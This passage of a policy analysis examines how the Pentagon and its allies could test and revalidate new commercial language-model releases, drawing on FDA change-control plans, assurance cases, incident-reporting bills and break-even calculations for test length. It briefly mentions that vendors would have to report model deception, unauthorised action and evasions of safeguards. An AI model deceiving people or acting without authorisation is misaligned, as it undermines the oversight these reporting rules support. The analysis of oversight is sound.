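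It is hard to tell how much a change matters before testing it. A one-line edit to the instructions may harm performance more than a new model does. The brigade could run its standing test set after every change and use the result to decide whether a longer assessment is needed. Its approval of the system would end after six months, or earlier if the system failed this test after a change.

Whether a system stays in use after its approval ends should depend on the task. Staff can keep using a tool for travel forms while testers finish reassessing it. They should stop using a system that nominates targets unless a named commander signs a short extension and records the reason. The House draft would allow this, since it provides for "conditional or temporary operational use" as long as the Pentagon sets requirements for reducing the risk and notifying others.

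### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI. A company may want to retrain its software every few months, but many changes to an approved device require a new application. In December 2022 Congress allowed companies to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without applying again.

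The FDA's guidance calls for three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the company plans to make. A modification protocol explains what data the company will use, how it will retrain and test the software, what results it must achieve and how it will release the update. An impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the company will control the risks.

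For example, a company whose program finds collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it with added images from new scanners. The plan would specify the test images and the lowest acceptable accuracy. The company can release the retrained program if it passes, and otherwise keeps the old one. Using the program to find tumours would be a new purpose, so the company would have to apply again.

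The brigade's approving officer could sign a similar plan. It might allow a new release from the same vendor if all these conditions hold:

- Overall accuracy is no more than one point below the old version's, at the bottom of the confidence interval.
- The system handles 299 entries with easily confused friendly and enemy names without a mistake.
- After the analysts' check, the list stays within every error limit and incurs no more penalty points than before.
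- Two weeks of running alongside the old version reveal no new kind of serious error.

A release that met the conditions could go into use without another round of approvals, and one that didn't would need a full assessment. The officer would have agreed to the conditions before anyone knew the results, so enthusiasm for a new model could not lower the standard.

The medical scheme depends on conditions that a brigade lacks. A device company usually controls its own software and can describe what it will change. The brigade buys a general model and may learn nothing about how the new version differs, so its plan has to specify the test results a new version must achieve instead of the modifications. The device has a fixed medical purpose, but staff officers can give a language model a new task at any time. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis later, while a brigade will find it harder to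 check a model's answers and may face an enemy who plants false evidence. The FDA is independent of the companies it regulates, whereas the Pentagon's AI office both fields these systems and advises on how to test them.

Advance agreement therefore suits routine tasks with checkable answers. It could work for the brigade's list, translation and filling in forms. A plan for a targeting system would need an end date and a rule that suspends it when the enemy changes tactics, because tests written in peacetime may not cover what the enemy does next.

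### Keeping the argument up to date

An assurance case sets out the argument for relying on a system. It starts with a claim, such as "this system is fit to draft the brigade's daily summary", and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence and assumptions. British defence equipment has long needed a safety case, which is a type of assurance case.

For the brigade, one smaller claim might be that the draft rarely omits a unit, supported by the test on archived reports. Another might be that analysts catch most invented entries, supported by the study with planted errors. A third might be that incoming reports resemble those in the test, supported by the monthly share that arrives by radio. When the vendor releases a new model, only the first two claims need new evidence. When the brigade moves to a new sector, the third claim fails first, and testers must then check whether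 the other two still hold.

In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", which connect the safety argument to data from a system in use. In the brigade's version, if a weekly audit found six errors, a program would mark the claim about accuracy, and every claim that depends on it, as doubtful. An expert would still have to decide whether the original argument was sound and whether it left out a danger.

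A well-organised case can also give false confidence. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long. A headquarters could make the same mistake by assuming that a new version of a language model is fit because it is newer, and filling in the paperwork afterwards. Someone outside the project should therefore try to find the weakest claim in the case before the commander signs it.

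### Reporting incidents across the force

Ten brigades may each see one strange error and dismiss it, but a central office that receives all ten reports may find a common cause. The House draft would create a Pentagon-wide programme to collect such reports. Its definition of an incident covers unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, and a material loss of performance in real or realistic conditions. It also covers near misses, in which the system could foreseeably have caused significant harm but did not.

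The programme would protect people who report in good faith from retaliation. A designated official would look for trends in the reports, send out warnings, and sort reports by whether they need a response from the whole department, one programme or a local unit. For department-wide problems, the official would require a written plan and confirmation that the fixes were in place before use continued. The draft requires confirmation only that the fixes have been made, not that they work. The official could order retesting, but the draft does not make it compulsory.

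Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes many details of the proposal as vague; for example, the draft requires "prompt" reports but sets no deadline. The Senate committee's version of the defence bill included a centralised repository for incident reports, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated by the two chambers, which may differ from the May draft.

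Vendors often learn of a problem before their customers do. U.S. Senator Gillibrand's June bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would require companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon to report stolen models, foreign intrusions and tampering within 72 hours. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour they had not already disclosed, such as deception or unauthorised action.

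The bill would also require realistic tests, fallback procedures, logs and continuous monitoring before the Pentagon approved AI for uses such as lethal targeting. But the approval would apply to an application, and the approval rules do not cover replacing the model inside it.

In October Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed a narrower bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to describe their security measures, who has access to their models and any past evasions of safeguards. At least every 90 days, they would also have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. The bill keeps the deadlines of 72 hours and seven days.

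The 90-day certificate would confirm what a company had told the Pentagon about its security and its models' behaviour, but not that a model was fit for any task. The company might also replace the model between certificates. As Vincent describes it, the seven days would start when the company discovered that a problem was material, which gives the company some control over the deadline. Under the June bill, the seven days would start when the company discovered behaviour that official guidance listed or that a reasonable person would consider likely to be material.

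Neither bill's reporting rules seem to cover an ordinary update that makes a model slightly worse at reading unit names. The vendor would probably not know about the decline, which is neither a security incident nor alarming behaviour. The House programme could cover it if the loss of performance was material, but somebody in a brigade would have to notice and report it first. Vendors' warnings also need to reach the units that use the model. The June bill names the contracting officer, the Pentagon's AI office and several other headquarters bodies as recipients of vendors' reports, but not those units. Unless one of the recipients passes the warning on, the brigade could keep using a model that its vendor already knows is faulty.

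## How long testing should hold up a new model

Waiting for test results delays any improvements the new model would bring, but skipping the test could leave a headquarters using a worse model for months without knowing. Which does more harm depends on the task, how long the new version will stay in use and how likely it is to be worse than the old one. The Pentagon has orders both to hurry and to test, but none yet specifies how many days a test may take.

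### What the American rules require

The 30-day target comes from the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), a memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told its AI office to agree with vendors on a delivery schedule that "enables" deployment of the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Read literally, the memo requires the office and vendors to be able to deliver a model within 30 days, but doesn't require any unit to switch to it by then. A brigade could receive the model on day 30 and test it for another fortnight before using it.

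The rest of the memo, by contrast, favours faster fielding. Hegseth told officials to remove "blockers" to it in areas including "test and evaluation and certification", and to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The AI office must report each month on how fast its main projects deploy. It must also measure their usage and effect on the mission, but Hegseth did not ask for error rates. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in statute. That includes most testing requirements for language models, because the legal duty to hold an operational test applies to major weapon programmes and the 2024 manual on testing AI is only department policy.

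President Trump's Memorandum 11 requires both speed and testing. It directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their buying procedures for "rapid onboarding" from several vendors. The memorandum also requires "rigorous" measures, including testing, to assure that systems work. The director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, had the same 120 days to submit standard test methods for review. Officials can classify these methods, so the public may never see them.

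The memorandum's public text does not require new models to be deployed within a month, but Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum does. They may have had Hegseth's memo in mind, though a classified annex was also due by September. They also write that Trump did not identify an office responsible for assurance or direct any funding to it. He named no single office, but he made specific officials responsible for the test methods and for a joint strategy on assurance.

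Congress had already chosen a different approach. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence act that became law on 18 December 2025, tells the Pentagon to set "assessment levels" according to the risk of each use. The same model could then need a light check for travel forms and a demanding one for targeting. A team led by the Pentagon's AI chief must write the assessment framework, including "time periods for validating" models, by 1 June 2027. The framework must also let the Pentagon reuse other agencies' assessments, which could save weeks of work.

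The Pentagon then has until 1 January 2028 to assess every major AI system. To count as major, a system must affect an important information system, have at least 500 users a year and support military or administrative work. Maven and GenAI.mil appear to qualify, but a tool used by ten analysts in one brigade would not. Section 1533 does not prohibit the Pentagon from fielding a system before assessing it. A vendor that releases a model every quarter will release about six between the law's enactment and the framework's deadline.

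The defence act for 2027 may add more. Besides its rules on revalidation, the May draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create a "Rapid Deployment Framework" for bringing models onto the Pentagon's shared platforms. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The House passed its version of the act on 22 July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee, but the text since negotiated with the Senate may not keep these proposals. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on testing in general, including regional test centres and an alternative test pathway for selected programmes.

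Autonomous weapons have their own policy, Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It already requires testers to check that no change made to a weapon after its operational test has degraded its critical safety features, using automated regression tests where feasible. Trump ordered an update by 3 September 2026, with a review every year after that. In late July Tan was still calling for an update, and no revised version appears to be public. The directive covers weapons, so it would not apply to a model that only drafts a daily summary.

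### The case for speed

Hegseth first argues that frontier models are "becoming smarter and more robust every day". This is true on average, but a headquarters benefits only if the new version is better at the task the headquarters uses it for. If the current model fills in 99 travel forms out of 100 correctly, an upgrade can prevent at most one error per 100 forms, but could add many if the new model is worse at the task. Waiting does much more harm when the current model can't do the task at all and the new one might.

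He also argues that military AI is a race in which "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This argument is most convincing for cyber defence, because attackers can use a public model on the day of its release, and defenders who wait a month face better-equipped attackers in the meantime. It is much less clear what a rival gains when an American office uses last month's model to fill in travel forms. Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends more on how widely a force uses a technology than on who fields the most advanced version first. If they are right, a month's delay matters less than whether staff know how to use the models they have, though slow approvals can also stop a tool from spreading.

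Delaying a new model also wastes staff time. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael as saying that AI could draft in five hours a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200. The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. If every one of them took 200 hours, AI would save about 22,750 hours a month. Michael's figures are an example, not a measurement, and they compare AI with no AI. An office that already has a working model loses only the extra time the next model would save. If the next one cuts five hours to four, a month's delay wastes about 117 hours across all the reports. His example therefore supports getting a first model to staff quickly much more than it supports rushing the replacement.

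Staff who have to wait may also use their personal phones to access public tools, which nobody has tested for military work. This risk grows as the tools available at work fall further behind those people can use at home. Memorandum 11 directs agencies to close that gap.

The last argument is that people learn more from using a model than from testing it. Hegseth wants feedback from operators "within days not years", and more than a million users will certainly meet cases that no tester imagined. But they can report only the errors they notice, and they will seldom notice that a unit is missing from a list. Hegseth also wants to base future funding decisions mainly on usage and mission impact, but a model can be popular without being accurate. Testers can learn many of the same lessons by running the new version alongside the old one, without showing a commander untested answers.

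### The case for testing first

A strike on the wrong building can't be undone, which is a decisive reason to test a targeting system before anyone relies on it. That reason doesn't apply to a model that handles travel forms, because if a new version makes the forms worse, the office can correct them and go back to the old version. An office that applies it to everything will hold up many harmless tools.

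Kane and Chaudhry argue that hurried testing is self-defeating, because operators learn not to trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then work around it. That could happen after a bad mistake, even if automation bias makes staff too trusting at first. But they give no example of a unit that abandoned a language model for this reason. Overtrust may be the more immediate problem, since GenAI.mil has attracted a great many users without any published results on its accuracy.

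They also cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those models are now old, and the questions tested what the models remembered rather than how well they read a document. The figures are a good reason to check a model's facts, but if the old version invents answers just as often, keeping it for another month does not protect anyone. The case for delay is that the new version might be worse, or might have new faults that users don't expect.

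Advocates of speed reasonably complain that testing has no natural end. Testers can always think of another scenario, and an office that dislikes a tool can block it by asking for one more trial. A deadline prevents this, but someone also has to decide what happens if testing isn't finished by then. The new version of a low-risk tool could go into use anyway, but a targeting tool should stay on the old version until the tests are complete. Kane and Chaudhry call the Pentagon's recent removal of barriers "long overdue" but insufficient without more people and facilities for evaluation.

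### When a test is worth the wait

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a headquarters uses a model that gets 4 per cent of its outputs wrong. A new version has a 90 per cent chance of being better, with an error rate of 2 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of being worse, with an error rate of 12 per cent. (All these numbers are invented.)

If the headquarters adopts the new version untested, it can expect an error rate of 3 per cent:

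0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%

That is better than the old model's 4 per cent, so adopting it blindly beats never adopting it. A test that always detects the bad version would let the headquarters keep the old model in that case, which lowers the expected rate to 2.2 per cent:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 4% = 2.2%

But during the test, the headquarters still has the old model's 4 per cent. Suppose the test lasts *t* days and the new version's useful life, counted from its release, is *L* days. Testing produces fewer errors if

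4*t* + 2.2(*L* − *t*) < 3*L*

which simplifies to *L* > 2.25*t*. A 30-day test is worthwhile if the version will last at least 68 days, and a one-week test if it will last at least 16.

At 100 outputs a day, a version that lasts 90 days would produce 270 errors on average if adopted untested. A 30-day test would reduce the total to 252, and an equally accurate one-week test to about 211. Most of the benefit of a faster test comes from using a good new model sooner.

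The same result has a more general form. If the new version is good, testing delays an improvement of *g* points for *t* days. If it is bad, testing prevents a deterioration of *b* points for the version's whole life. With a probability *q* that the version is bad, testing pays when

*q* × *b* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *g* × *t*

In the example, *g* is 2 and *b* is 8. The answer depends heavily on *q*:

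| Chance that the new version is bad | Expected error rate if untested | Life needed for a one-week test | Life needed for a 30-day test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 34 days | 143 days |
| 10% | 3% | 16 days | 68 days |
| 20% | 4% | Any life longer than the test | Any life longer than the test |
| 30% | 5% | Always pays | Always pays |

At 30 per cent, an untested upgrade is worse on average than keeping the old model, so the headquarters loses nothing by waiting.

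Nobody has published how often new releases are worse at military tasks, so *q* is the hardest number to estimate. A headquarters can work it out from its own updates, but only slowly. After ten good updates in a row, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of a bad one is still 26 per cent, which is above the level at which testing is always worthwhile.

The calculation assumes that the test is always right, that the headquarters uses the model at a steady rate, that the old version remains available and that all errors do equal harm. It also assumes that nobody would notice a bad version while using it. Changing these assumptions can greatly change the answer.

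Suppose the test catches 80 per cent of bad versions and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good ones. A version must then last about 85 days for a 30-day test to be worthwhile, compared with 68 days if the test were perfect.

If auditors check 200 outputs a week and a new version raises the error rate from 4 to 12 per cent, the expected number of errors in their sample rises from eight to 24, and they will almost certainly notice the increase in the first week. The headquarters can then return to the old version, so releasing a version untested exposes it to only about seven days of extra errors. On these numbers, testing beforehand is worthwhile only if it takes about three days or less. Careful monitoring can therefore replace most advance testing of a tool whose errors are easy to find and correct. It can't do so for target nominations, because a bad version might stay in use until it is replaced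 without anyone discovering the errors.

A long test is harder to justify when the old model has begun to fail. Suppose a new enemy trick raises the old model's error rate from 4 to 10 per cent, while the new version's two possible rates stay the same. Switching would now remove eight errors per 100 outputs if the new version is good, and add only two if it is bad. A 30-day test would be worthwhile only if the new version lasted about three years, so the headquarters should switch at once. Hegseth's instruction to act as if at war makes most sense in this situation.

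If every error does twice as much harm, the answer stays the same, because the benefit of testing and the harm from waiting both double. But if only the bad version's errors are twice as harmful, perhaps because analysts have not learned to catch them, an untested release does as much harm on average as a model with a 4.2 per cent error rate. That is more harm than the old model does, so testing is always worthwhile.

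The cost of an error also matters when the new version has some other advantage. Suppose it saves one minute of staff time on every output, whether or not it makes more errors:

| Time lost to each error | Life needed to justify a 30-day test |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | None, since even the bad version saves time overall |
| 20 minutes | 630 days |
| 1 hour | 156 days |
| 10 hours | 75 days |

A clerk can probably correct a travel form in ten minutes, so the travel office should adopt the new version as soon as it passes security checks. A wrong location in a plan may waste many hours of other people's work, far more than the minute the new version saves.

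A test also needn't take a month if it only has to catch a large decline. Suppose testers check 200 outputs and reject the version if they find 12 or more errors. If the outputs are independent, they will reject the good version or accept the bad one less than 1 per cent of the time. At ten minutes an output, one expert could check all 200 in about 33 hours. Testers need longer to look for rare but serious errors, or to measure how well people catch the new version's mistakes.

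A headquarters can also make a long test worthwhile by skipping releases. If a vendor releases a version every 45 days, a 30-day test of each one isn't worthwhile with the original numbers. The test is worthwhile if the headquarters adopts only every second version and keeps it for 90 days, provided that the vendor supports the version for that long.

A few days of testing on the standing test set, followed by a staged release, would be sensible for a new model used for the brigade's daily summary. Testing of a system that nominates targets should have no automatic deadline. Section 1533 allows the timing to vary by task, whereas Hegseth's 30-day deadline applies to every new model.

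### What happens in practice

The Pentagon's best-documented delay involved security testing and had little to do with performance tests. When officials announced GenAI.mil, they told reporters that ChatGPT would soon join it. ChatGPT arrived after the security testing that Tucker reported, almost eight months after Hegseth set the 30-day target.

ChatGPT was new to the portal, so later versions may be added faster if they can reuse some of the security work. The target also runs from a model's public release, and ChatGPT was already an established product. Even so, waiving accuracy tests would not have removed the months of security work. To meet its target, the Pentagon would have to shorten the security process or start it before a model's release.

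According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight on 1 May 2026, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. If each of the eight supplied a new model every quarter, testers would have 32 models a year to assess, or about one every 11 days. Each model might also have dozens of uses.

The Pentagon has reduced its independent oversight of testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that he expected to save $300 million a year and that staffing has since partly recovered.

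*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a June report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the reorganisation had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its 2025 list. The office had about 1.4 programmes per civilian post when it had 126 such posts, and would have had nearly six with 30, not counting military staff. Some of the remaining officers had to oversee weapons outside their expertise, and a halt to one support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They told the GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The reorganisation also abolished the office's senior deputy director posts, and the negotiated defence bill for 2027 includes a section on deputy directors.

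Most language models are not on that list, so the cuts affect them mainly when they form part of a weapon programme. Staff shortages at the Pentagon's AI office matter more for everyday tools. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the office's Responsible AI Division was responsible for speeding up adoption by building trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring". *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation.

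The auditors also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four had not identified its operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Marine Corps said the department's tools for responsible AI were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force said companies' proprietary models lacked transparency (Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026)). Ten projects cannot represent the Pentagon's 378 or more, and the auditors ran the survey in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's memo. The answers about monitoring still matter, because the argument that the military learns more from using a model than from testing it depends on somebody recording what happens in use.

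The department's council on responsible AI, where offices could have shared such lessons, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four components told the GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they ran into during that time. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing.

If a headquarters loses half its testers, a two-week test of a new model may take four weeks. In the worked example, the version would then have to last 63 days instead of 32 to justify the test. A manager with too few testers and a fixed deadline will probably shorten the test, however risky the task is. More testers and reusable test sets would shorten the wait without reducing the evidence.

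### British and allied rules

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It makes teams responsible for an AI system throughout its life, from planning to disposal, so testing does not end when the system enters service. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and projects with greater ethical risks need more senior approval. In this respect it resembles Section 1533 more than Hegseth's memo. JSP 936 has no equivalent of the 30-day target, and it doesn't specify how many days a British brigade should spend testing a new release of a commercial model.

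In 2021, NATO's members agreed on principles for using AI. Under the principle of reliability, each application should have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and testing should cover those uses throughout the application's life cycle. A model that passed testing for summarising reports would therefore need new evidence before being used to propose targets. The principles leave the procedures to NATO and national certification bodies. In its revised 2024 AI strategy, the alliance called for a network of test facilities that members could share, which would help smaller countries that cannot test every release themselves.

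NATO said in April 2025 that it had bought its version of Maven six months after setting out the requirement, and called this one of the fastest purchases in its history. Those six months were for buying a whole platform, so they do not show how long NATO would test a new model inside it.

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires countries that have joined the protocol, including many allies, to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises countries to repeat this review when they modify a weapon they have already approved. A new model that chooses a drone's targets would clearly warrant another review. Lawyers are less certain whether the duty extends to a planning tool that only advises people. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it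 reviews new weapons under its own policy.

An ally that uses an American platform may have to accept a new model on the vendor's schedule or the Pentagon's. Its own rules may require evidence that the new version is fit for the task, but it can gather that evidence in time only if its contract provides advance notice and continued access to the old version.
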